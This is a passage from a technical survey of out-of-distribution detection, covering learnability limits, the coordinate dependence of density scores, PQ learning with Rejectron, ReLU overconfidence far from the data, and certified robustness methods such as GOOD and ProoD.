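If the in-distribution support is convex, the learner can safely accept the convex hull of its training examples, the smallest convex set that contains them, because the whole hull lies inside the support. This works on a line with a fixed sample size, but it can fail completely in a plane. Suppose nearly all in-distribution inputs lie on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite set of examples is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it misses almost all of these inputs. Requiring the distribution to have a density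 rules out this case, because the edge then has probability zero, but the inputs may still concentrate in a very thin ring. The number of examples the learner needs grows without limit as the ring gets thinner.

| What the learner knows | Sample size may depend on the distribution | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Supports are disjoint | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Supports are more than a known distance apart | Learnable | Learnable if the in-distribution support has a known size limit |
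| Supports are disjoint and one density is smooth, with known constants | Learnable | Learnable if the in-distribution support has a known size limit |
| Supports are disjoint and the in-distribution support is convex (two or more dimensions) | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The same, and the in-distribution inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable, even with a size limit |

"Not learnable" in the table means that no learner succeeds on every domain that fits the description. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because nobody picks the test domain to defeat the detector.

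They also examine whether a learner can train a detector and a classifier separately and then apply one after the other, as the minimax switch does. This works when the in-distribution and OOD supports are disjoint, but when they overlap, the combination may be worse than a single joint decision. Suppose 60 per cent of inputs are in-distribution, split equally between two labels, and the OOD inputs are indistinguishable from them. The detector accepts every input because most are in-distribution, and the classifier then picks a label and is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Always answering "OOD" would be wrong only 60 per cent of the time.

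### Why an exact density does not define OOD

Engineers often estimate the density of the training data and treat inputs with a low density as OOD. This has worked poorly. For instance, density models trained on CIFAR-10 fail to flag photographs of house numbers as OOD. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the method can fail even if the estimated density is exactly right.

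A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how one measures the input. If $z = f(x)$ is another way to record the same information, then in one dimension

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose a post office handles cubic parcels with sides of up to one metre, and the probability density of the side length $x$ is $2x$. A clerk could record the side length, the surface area, $6x^2$, or the volume, $x^3$, since each determines the other two.

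| Side of the parcel | Density by side | Density by surface area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.20 | 0.167 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 m | 1.80 | 0.167 | 0.74 |

A rule that flags the 5 per cent of parcels with the lowest probability density flags those with sides below 22 centimetres if the clerk records lengths, and those with sides above 97 centimetres if the clerk records volumes. If the clerk records surface areas, all parcels have the same density, so the rule cannot distinguish between them.

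Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous score with a positive lower bound, some invertible change of coordinates makes the new density equal to the score at every point, and it only needs to change one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without altering the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, therefore does not fix the problem.

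In their image example, which uses ordinary pixel values, nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they occupy a thousandth of the colour volume of the black ones, so both have the same density and a density rule flags only the dark grey pixels.

One remedy is to divide the density by a second density that models anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But choosing the second density means guessing how OOD inputs are distributed, which the minimax formulation is meant to avoid.

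The argument assumes a density that is positive everywhere. Where the density is exactly zero, it stays zero under any smooth invertible change of coordinates, so an exact density would identify OOD inputs that lie there. Liu and colleagues' setup, which has two disjoint regions, is such a case. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real data sets are completely disjoint, since even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels makes every image possible. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, whom Fang and colleagues cite, argued in 2021 that very small errors in the estimated density can make detection fail even without any overlap.

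Together with the results of Garov and Chaudhuri, this poses a problem for the learner. Knowing that two supports are disjoint, which is true in any coordinates, is not enough to learn from. The size of a gap, the smoothness of a density and the convexity of a support all depend on the choice of coordinates. The performance of a detector that uses distance from the training data as a proxy for membership is therefore limited by the coordinates in which it measures distance. This is true even of a fitted Gaussian mixture, whose density is guaranteed to approach zero far from the data.

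### What unlabelled test inputs add

So far, the learner has had to fix its detector before seeing any test inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) first gives the learner a batch of unlabeled test inputs, then lets it abstain on some of them. Its guarantees hold for any test distribution.

Abstaining is necessary because the labels of some test inputs may be impossible to predict, and the batch is necessary because OOD inputs can lie undetected between training examples. Suppose the true labelling rule is positive on some unknown interval of a line and negative everywhere else, and all the training examples are negative. The positive interval could then lie in any stretch between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones. Without a batch, all the test inputs could fall in the one stretch where the classifier is wrong.

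A learner given a batch of test inputs can check whether unusually many fall between the same two training examples. Suppose 30 of 100 test inputs do, and no other stretch contains more than 5. If the learner abstains on the crowded stretch and answers "negative" elsewhere, it makes at most 5 errors. The domain on which every learner above failed had all its OOD inputs at a single point, which would also be easy to notice in a batch.

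Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution and $f$ the true labelling rule, which must be the same for both. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $A$ of inputs on which it is willing to answer. The guarantee, known as PQ learning, limits two probabilities:

$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[x \in A \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)\big], \qquad \text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[x \notin A\big].$$

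Errors are counted on test inputs, but rejections are counted on training inputs. If the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$ do not overlap, the learner may have to reject the entire test set, so there is no general limit on test rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on $Q$ is at most $\text{rej}_P$, the rejection rate on $P$, plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Inputs that are at most $\Lambda$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$ count as overlapping, and the learner rejects them with a total probability of at most $\Lambda\,\text{rej}_P$ under $Q$.

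Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled training examples, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance $t$. It assumes that $f$ belongs to a known class $C$ of two-label classifiers, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ from $C$ that fits all the training examples, and let $A$ be the whole input space.
2. Search $C$ for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs in $A$ as possible.
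3. If they disagree on at most a fraction $t$ of the test inputs, stop and return $h$ and $A$.
4. Otherwise, remove from $A$ every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and go back to step 2.

Each removal takes out more than a fraction $t$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/t$ removals. The search in step 2 is an ordinary training problem on an artificial data set, which contains $n+1$ copies of each training example with the label that $h$ gives it, and one copy of each test input in $A$ with the opposite label. Because of the copies, disagreeing with $h$ on a single training example adds more errors than disagreeing on all the test inputs could remove.

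The error guarantee holds because the true rule $f$ is one of the candidates for $c$. Since $f$ agrees with $h$ on every training example, the algorithm could not have stopped if $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $t$ of the accepted test inputs. The rejection guarantee holds because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and new inputs from $P$ are statistically like the training inputs.

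If $C$ has VC dimension $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron achieves $\text{err}_Q \le 2t$ and $\text{rej}_P \le t$ for

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a million examples limit errors to 6.8 per cent and rejections to 3.4 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the limits are 57 and 29 per cent, which are too loose to be useful. The bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas learning without a change in distribution achieves $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the slower rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A version of the guarantee also holds against an opponent who inspects $h$ and then chooses the test inputs one by one.

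In one test, researchers trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and mixed capitals into the test set. A variant of the algorithm that ignores the training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. In another test, a simulated spammer found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them many times. The algorithm again rejected mainly the planted letters.

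Liu and colleagues allow any label probabilities in the OOD region, but Goldwasser and colleagues need to assume that $f$ belongs to $C$. If $C$ contained every possible function, step 2 could always find a $c$ that disagreed with $h$ on all test inputs outside the training set, and the learner would reject them all. The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in $C$ is perfect. If the best has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, errors and rejections may have to be of the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, or around 10 per cent for an $\eta$ of 1 per cent.

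Rejectron could replace the detector in the minimax rule. The classifier would keep its learned prediction on $A$ and give the uniform prediction elsewhere. But the theorem measures error by the number of wrong answers, so it does not limit the log score. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 1/9000 on 6.8 per cent of the test inputs, those inputs alone add 0.62 to the risk.

Rejections can also do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method when most rejections would fall on one group, such as people with dark skin in a system trained on light-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning at all.

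### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron calls an ordinary training algorithm as a subroutine, and that algorithm must find the best classifier in $C$. For many simple classes, nobody knows a fast way to do that. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the learner reject the test set as a whole. With high probability, the learner's error on the test distribution must be at most a chosen target if it accepts the test set, and it must accept if the training and test distributions are identical.

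The basic method compares moments, which are averages of products of the coordinates. The learner computes all moments up to degree $k$ on the test inputs and rejects if any differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and predicts with its sign. This works for any labelling rule that lies between two polynomials of degree $k$ whose average squared difference on the training distribution is small. If the moments match, that difference is also small on the test distribution.

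The method gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces (linear classifiers) and decision trees, among others, when the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. But Klivans and colleagues guarantee that it accepts a test batch only when the training and test distributions are the same. If 5 per cent of a post office's mail were foreign, the method might reject the whole batch, whereas a PQ learner could reject only the unfamiliar marks.

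*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach from classification to regression, including simple classes of neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for PQ learning when the training distribution is known and well behaved. The learner fits a classifier, then looks for a polynomial whose average over the test inputs with a given predicted label is much larger than the corresponding average over training inputs. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search until it finds no such polynomial. Each round removes a much larger share of the test distribution than of the training distribution. When the training inputs are binary and uniformly distributed, the running time for learning rules that compare a quadratic polynomial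 with a threshold falls from exponential to polynomial in the number of dimensions.

Without such knowledge of the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any learner that does the first into one that does the second. When the original learner accepts a test set, its classifier is good enough to use without any rejections. When it rejects, the difference it detected between the test and training sets gives a weak test for single inputs. The new learner combines many weak tests to divide the input space into regions. In some regions, the original learner accepts. Others contain almost only test inputs, which the new learner rejects. The rest contain almost only training inputs, so errors there add little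 to the error on the test distribution.

PQ learning of halfspaces for arbitrary training distributions was already known to be at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, and the equivalence implies that rejecting whole test sets is just as hard. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. The learner can then locate the halfspace's boundary precisely enough to identify the inputs on which its answer is certain, for any training and test distributions.

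Two other papers change the task. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to sequences of actions, where a system imitates an expert and must stop when its situation no longer resembles the expert's. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers the setting where no classifier in the class is perfect and the learner may reject the whole test set. It proposes a stricter error standard, under which the task is provably at least as hard as ordinary learning from imperfectly labelled data.

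## What neural networks predict far from their training data

ReLU networks, the most common kind, become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the probability of a single label approaches 1 along almost every straight line leading away from the origin, the input whose values are all zero. If confidence fell to $1/K$ instead, a classifier would need no separate detector.

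### Why confidence rises with distance

The theorem covers networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers between the units only multiply by weights and add constants. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is therefore an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many patterns, and each pattern holds on a convex region with flat sides.

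Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and re-enter it. The ray therefore crosses each region at most once, and after the last crossing it stays in one region for good. In that region, the logit of label $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k.$$

Let $k^*$ be the label with the largest $v_k^\top x$. Its probability is

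$$p(k^* \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne k^*} e^{-\alpha (v_{k^*} - v_k)^\top x \,-\, (a_{k^*} - a_k)}}.$$

Each difference $(v_{k^*} - v_k)^\top x$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability approaches 1.

With two labels, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. If that difference grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. If the other label is correct, the log score is 5.0 at distance 10 and 10.0 at distance 20, and it keeps rising by about 0.5 per unit. The uniform prediction scores 0.693 at any distance.

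The proof requires that no two labels have the same weights $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output is constant. The word "almost" excludes rays on which two labels tie for the fastest-growing logit.

In 2018, researchers multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until the network assigned some label 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

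Adjusting the output after training does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. A temperature of 5 would reduce the slope in the example from 0.5 to 0.1, and the confidence would reach 0.993 at distance 50 instead of 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because inputs far from the training data have high confidence.

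Some other classifiers do approach the minimax answer. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues prove that every label's probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

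$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ measures how much the weights of two labels can differ in total. With ten labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, a distance of 2.16 is enough to bring every probability within 0.01 of 0.1.

### Averaging over the output weights

Ordinary training selects a single value for every weight. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions from many possible sets of weights, according to how plausible each set is given the data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that averaging over the output layer's weights alone is enough to keep the confidence below 1.

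They consider two labels and give the output weights a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit of an input with hidden features $h$ then has mean $m = \mu^\top h$ and variance $v = h^\top \Sigma h$. A standard approximation to the average prediction is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Along a ray, the features eventually grow in proportion to distance. So do the logit's mean and standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$, so the fraction levels off. If both grow by 0.5 per unit of distance, the fraction approaches $1/\sqrt{\pi/8} = 1.60$, and the confidence approaches 0.83. The exact average approaches 0.84. Far out, each possible set of weights gives one label a probability near 1, and 84 per cent of them give the same label, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies above zero when its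 mean is one standard deviation above zero.

The log score for a wrong answer now levels off at about 1.8 instead of growing without bound, but it is still well above the 0.693 for a uniform prediction.

The general theorem gives an upper bound for the limit along any ray:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p \le \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda / 8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the weights in the direction in which they are least uncertain. If $\|\mu\|$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation in that direction is also 0.5, the bound is again 0.83. But if the standard deviation is only 0.05, the bound is within about one part in ten million of 1. Training data that determine some combination of the weights very precisely can therefore make the guarantee almost worthless, even though the actual confidence may be much lower than the bound.

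The Laplace approximation is one way to obtain the Gaussian with little computation. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. Engineers can apply it to a trained network without retraining. It doesn't change which label the network predicts, because the confidence is one half exactly where the mean logit is zero. A wider prior over the weights lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. The theorem covers only two labels, although Kristiadi and colleagues also found lower confidence far from the data in experiments with more.

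### Making the variance grow faster

The confidence levels off above one half because the variance of the logit grows only with the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced this to the finite number of ReLU features. They add to each logit a random function with mean zero, made of infinitely many ReLUs that switch on one after another as the input moves outwards. In one dimension, its variance is

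$$\frac{s^2 |x|^3}{3},$$

where $s^2$ is an adjustable scale. The added variance is zero at the origin, and rescaling the data keeps it negligible near the training examples. The mean of each logit stays the same.

The mean grows in proportion to the distance $d$, but the standard deviation now grows as $d^{1.5}$, so their ratio shrinks to zero and the confidence falls to one half. The table continues the two-label example, with $s^2 = 0.03$.

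| Distance | Fixed weights | Gaussian output weights | With the added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.786 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.562 |

The predicted probability approaches one half slowly because the ratio shrinks only with the square root of the distance. A larger $s^2$ would speed this up but also add more variance near the data.

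With more than two labels, each logit gets its own independent random function. Far from the data, these functions are much larger than the means, so each draw gives high probability to one label, picked almost at random. Averaged over many draws, the probability of each of the $K$ labels is close to $1/K$. The theorem establishes this limit for any number of labels. It relies on an approximation of the network as linear in its weights and on an approximate formula for the average of the softmax.

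Kristiadi and colleagues also add random functions to the hidden layers, because an unfamiliar image can be close to the training data in its pixels but far from it in its features. In their 2020 tests, they set a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images and measured the share of OOD images that also passed. For MNIST, adding the random functions reduced this share from 24.8 per cent with Gaussian output weights alone to 3.9 per cent. For CIFAR-10, it hardly changed, from 29.8 to 29.6 per cent, and for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 69.5 to 65.8 per cent. Using noise images to tune the scale of the random functions reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2 per cent but made the probabilities for familiar images slightly less well calibrated. A single scale per layer cannot give a high variance to unfamiliar photographs and a low variance to the training images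 near them.

### Confidence bounds from two densities

Another repair leaves the ReLU classifier as it is and overrides it far from the data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* computes the domain probability in the mixture formula from two densities, $p_{\text{in}}$ for familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ for OOD ones. Each is a mixture of Gaussians with a hundred centres. If $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to familiar inputs, the probability of any label satisfies

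$$p(k \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\, \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right).$$

Setting the learned probability in the mixture formula to 1, its maximum, gives the bound. The bound therefore holds for any classifier, however overconfident.

Its usefulness depends on the ratio of the familiar density to the OOD density, which falls to zero with distance if every OOD Gaussian is wider than every familiar one. The training procedure ensures this by keeping the OOD Gaussians at least twice as wide. For example, suppose there is one input dimension, ten labels and $\lambda = 1$, and both densities are Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for OOD ones. The ratio is then $2e^{-3x^2/8}$. Even if the softmax gives some label a probability of 1, the combined prediction gives it only 0.38 at distance 2, 0.16 at distance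 3 and 0.104 at distance 4.

At the centre, the same example limits the confidence to 0.70, which would be a large loss of confidence on familiar inputs. The loss shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because the narrower density has a much higher peak. In ten dimensions, the density ratio at the centre is 1,024 instead of 2, and the limit is 0.999.

The theorem also gives an explicit distance, calculated from the fitted Gaussians, beyond which no label has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$. The theorems about Bayesian averaging describe only what happens in the limit.

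Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, for the sample of OOD data that this method needs. The images affect how soon the confidence falls but not its limit of $1/K$, which follows from the widths of the Gaussians.

A second bound covers every input within a distance $R$ of a given one, by replacing $p_{\text{in}}$ with the highest value it could have in that ball and $p_{\text{out}}$ with the lowest. Meinke and Hein calculated the largest ball around each of 200 random noise images per data set in which no label could have a probability above $1.1/K$. They then searched each ball for the image that produced the highest confidence in other networks. For ordinary networks on all five data sets, they found an image in every ball with a higher confidence than the median for familiar test images. The same happened with outlier exposure, which trains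 a network to give the uniform prediction on a large set of OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the density method had a test error of 5.8 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for the ordinary network.

### What "far" means for an image

Theorems about rays concern inputs whose values grow without limit, but the pixel values of an image normally lie between 0 and 1, so images lie in a bounded box. The diagonal of this box is 28 units long for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 55 units long for CIFAR-10. The theorem of Hein and colleagues therefore does not prove that a ReLU network is overconfident on any possible image. The guarantees for the repaired networks have the same limitation, because a prediction that approaches $1/K$ in the limit might still be confident everywhere in the box.

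Experiments are needed to determine whether a network is overconfident inside the box. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test but clipped the pixel values to the allowed range, so that the scaled noise formed valid images. Ordinary networks were more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of these images. They were less overconfident on natural OOD images, but the problem was still large. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. A uniform prediction would have a confidence of 0.10.

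Many OOD images are close to the training data in the ordinary sense. A handwritten letter, for example, is about as close to a digit as some digits are to each other. A guarantee for such inputs has to hold at a known place inside the box.

### Training against the worst nearby image

For images, Hein and colleagues proposed confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), which lowers the confidence directly during training. Half of each batch consists of labelled images from the training distribution, and the other half is smoothed random noise. On the noise images, the loss is the logarithm of the highest label probability, so it is lowest when the classifier gives every label the same probability.

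A network can learn to give low confidence on the noise images without learning to do so on slightly different ones. The adversarial version of the method, ACET, first changes each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, moving each pixel by at most 0.3 over 40 small steps. It then trains the network to be less confident on the changed image. The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks in 2018. The last row uses a stronger search with 200 steps.

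| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise changed to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET came close to the minimax answer on noise but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images. Its test error was 8.4 per cent, slightly lower than the 8.9 per cent for ordinary training.

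The ray theorem still applies to these networks because they use ReLUs. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

ACET also gives no guarantee inside the box. A search that fails to find a confident image may simply have missed it.

### Certified bounds around OOD images

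A certificate replaces the search with a calculation that covers every possible change up to a given size. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation, which starts with an interval for each pixel, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and works out an interval for every unit, one layer at a time. For the upper end of a unit's interval, it combines positive weights with the upper ends of the inputs and negative weights with the lower ends. If a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value is at most $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$ and at least $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$.

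At the output layer, the intervals give an upper bound $D_{kl}$ on the difference between any two logits, $z_k - z_l$. The confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is then at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^K e^{-D_{kl}}}, \qquad \text{with } D_{kk} = 0.$$

With ten labels, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, the confidence is at most 0.227. The intervals are often wider than necessary because they don't account for two units depending on the same pixels. In an ordinary network, this extra width builds up from layer to layer until the bound is useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the bound low around OOD images, again from the 80 Million Tiny Images. They call the method GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection.

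One network trained on CIFAR-10 provably gives no label more than 22.7 per cent confidence for a photograph of a chimpanzee, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.01 (about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps). A network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the original photograph but high confidence on a version changed within the same limit.

The guaranteed AUC summarizes results across many images. It is the share of pairs of one familiar and one OOD image in which the familiar image is certain to have higher confidence, however an opponent changes the OOD image within the limit. It is zero for ordinary networks because no useful upper bound on their confidence on the changed image is available.

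| Trained on | Largest change per pixel | OOD images | AUC without changes | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Digits | 0.3 | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Digits | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.2% |

The digit network had an average confidence of 27 per cent on unchanged letters, against 92 per cent for an ordinary network, although it had never seen a letter in training. But almost none of this low confidence is certified to survive changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

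In the last row, demanding low confidence around all the Tiny Images also lowers the confidence on familiar images, because some Tiny Images show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Applying the certified loss to only the easiest 80 per cent of OOD images raised the ordinary AUC from 70.0 to 85.6 per cent but lowered the guaranteed AUC to 42.3 per cent.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the density method on these neighbourhoods and found its bounds useless. Even around pure noise, the bound on confidence was higher than the highest confidence on familiar test images. The method measures distance with an ellipsoid fitted to the data, and in high dimensions an ellipsoid must be enormous to contain all small changes to every pixel.

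### Certifying the domain probability instead

Interval bounds work best for shallow networks, which are less accurate classifiers. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this problem by certifying only the domain probability. Their system, ProoD, uses the mixture formula with an ordinary deep classifier and a separate five-layer network, the discriminator, which estimates the domain probability $w(x)$. Since no learned probability exceeds 1, the confidence near an image $x$ is at most

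$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{x'} w(x'),$$

where $x'$ ranges over all permitted changes. With ten labels, a domain probability of at most 0.05 limits the confidence to 0.145, whatever the classifier does.

The same system's prediction provably approaches uniform along a ray if the outputs of the discriminator's last hidden layer keep growing, which they did in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked. These outputs come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and Meinke and colleagues force all the weights applied to them to be negative. As the outputs grow, the discriminator's logit falls without limit, so the domain probability approaches zero and the prediction approaches $1/K$. In an ordinary network, the same linear growth causes overconfidence. If the discriminator's logit falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, a two-label classifier has a confidence of at most 0.503 at distance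 10 and 0.50002 at distance 20.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.01 per cent for an ordinary network. With house numbers as the OOD images and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, its guaranteed AUC was 53.3 per cent. The strongest attacks lowered the actual AUC to 54.1 per cent, so the guarantee was close to the true worst case. On larger photographs of nine types of animal, the guaranteed AUC was 57.5 per cent against flowers and 67.4 per cent against aircraft. For CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC against house numbers was much lower, at 19.7 per cent.

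The discriminator is a weak detector by itself, with an AUC of 72.6 per cent on unchanged images of house numbers. The combined system reached 98.3 per cent because its classifier had also learned to give low confidence on OOD images. The discriminator is useful when an attack defeats the classifier.

A guaranteed AUC depends only on how confidences rank, so it does not ensure that any of them is low. Training the discriminator on equal numbers of familiar and OOD images makes it too cautious for most uses, so Meinke and colleagues add a constant to its logit. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which corresponds to about 20 familiar inputs for every OOD one. If the discriminator's logit is guaranteed to stay below $-2$ around some image, the confidence there is at most 0.21 before the shift and 0.76 after it. The shift keeps the order of the discriminator's scores but raises the upper bound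 on confidence, which matters for the worst-case log score.

These certificates also depend on training with a suitable sample of OOD images, and each one covers only the neighbourhood of one image. The finding that they carry over to new kinds of OOD image is empirical. Meinke and colleagues add that no method at the time could give a useful bound on how many changed OOD images would pass a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images.

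Their tests also show why certificates are useful. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUC of 74.5 per cent for ACET on CIFAR-10 when an attack changed CIFAR-100 images. A year later, Meinke and colleagues measured 4.0 per cent. They had retrained ACET with a different architecture and different OOD images, which may explain part of the drop, but they also showed that better attacks broke the published version.

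### Later certificates and attacks

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for larger networks. It averages a score over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise, and this average cannot change quickly as the input changes. If a score between 0 and 1 has a smoothed value of 0.2, it can rise to at most 0.56 within a distance of one standard deviation of the noise. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this property to bound the confidence around OOD images. The bound applies when the total squared change over all pixels is within a set limit, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

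*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies smoothing to photographs of manufactured goods. For one product, it certifies an AUC of 98.2 per cent for changes with a total length of up to 0.2. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which eventually hides the defects the detector is supposed to find.

Certificates have usually covered smaller input changes than researchers allow when testing attacks. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), certified methods were not competitive with adversarially trained ones at the common limit of 8/255 per pixel, about three times the 0.01 used for CIFAR-10 above.

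Uncertified confidence remains easy to manipulate. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures how well softmax confidence separates normal images from attacked ones. The AUC was 0.370 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, both below the 0.5 of random guessing, because the attack makes the network very confident in a wrong label. A score for how stable the decision is under small changes had an AUC of 0.73 at 8/255. That AUC fell to 0.05 when the attack was also designed to keep the decision stable, although such attacks changed the network's answer less often.

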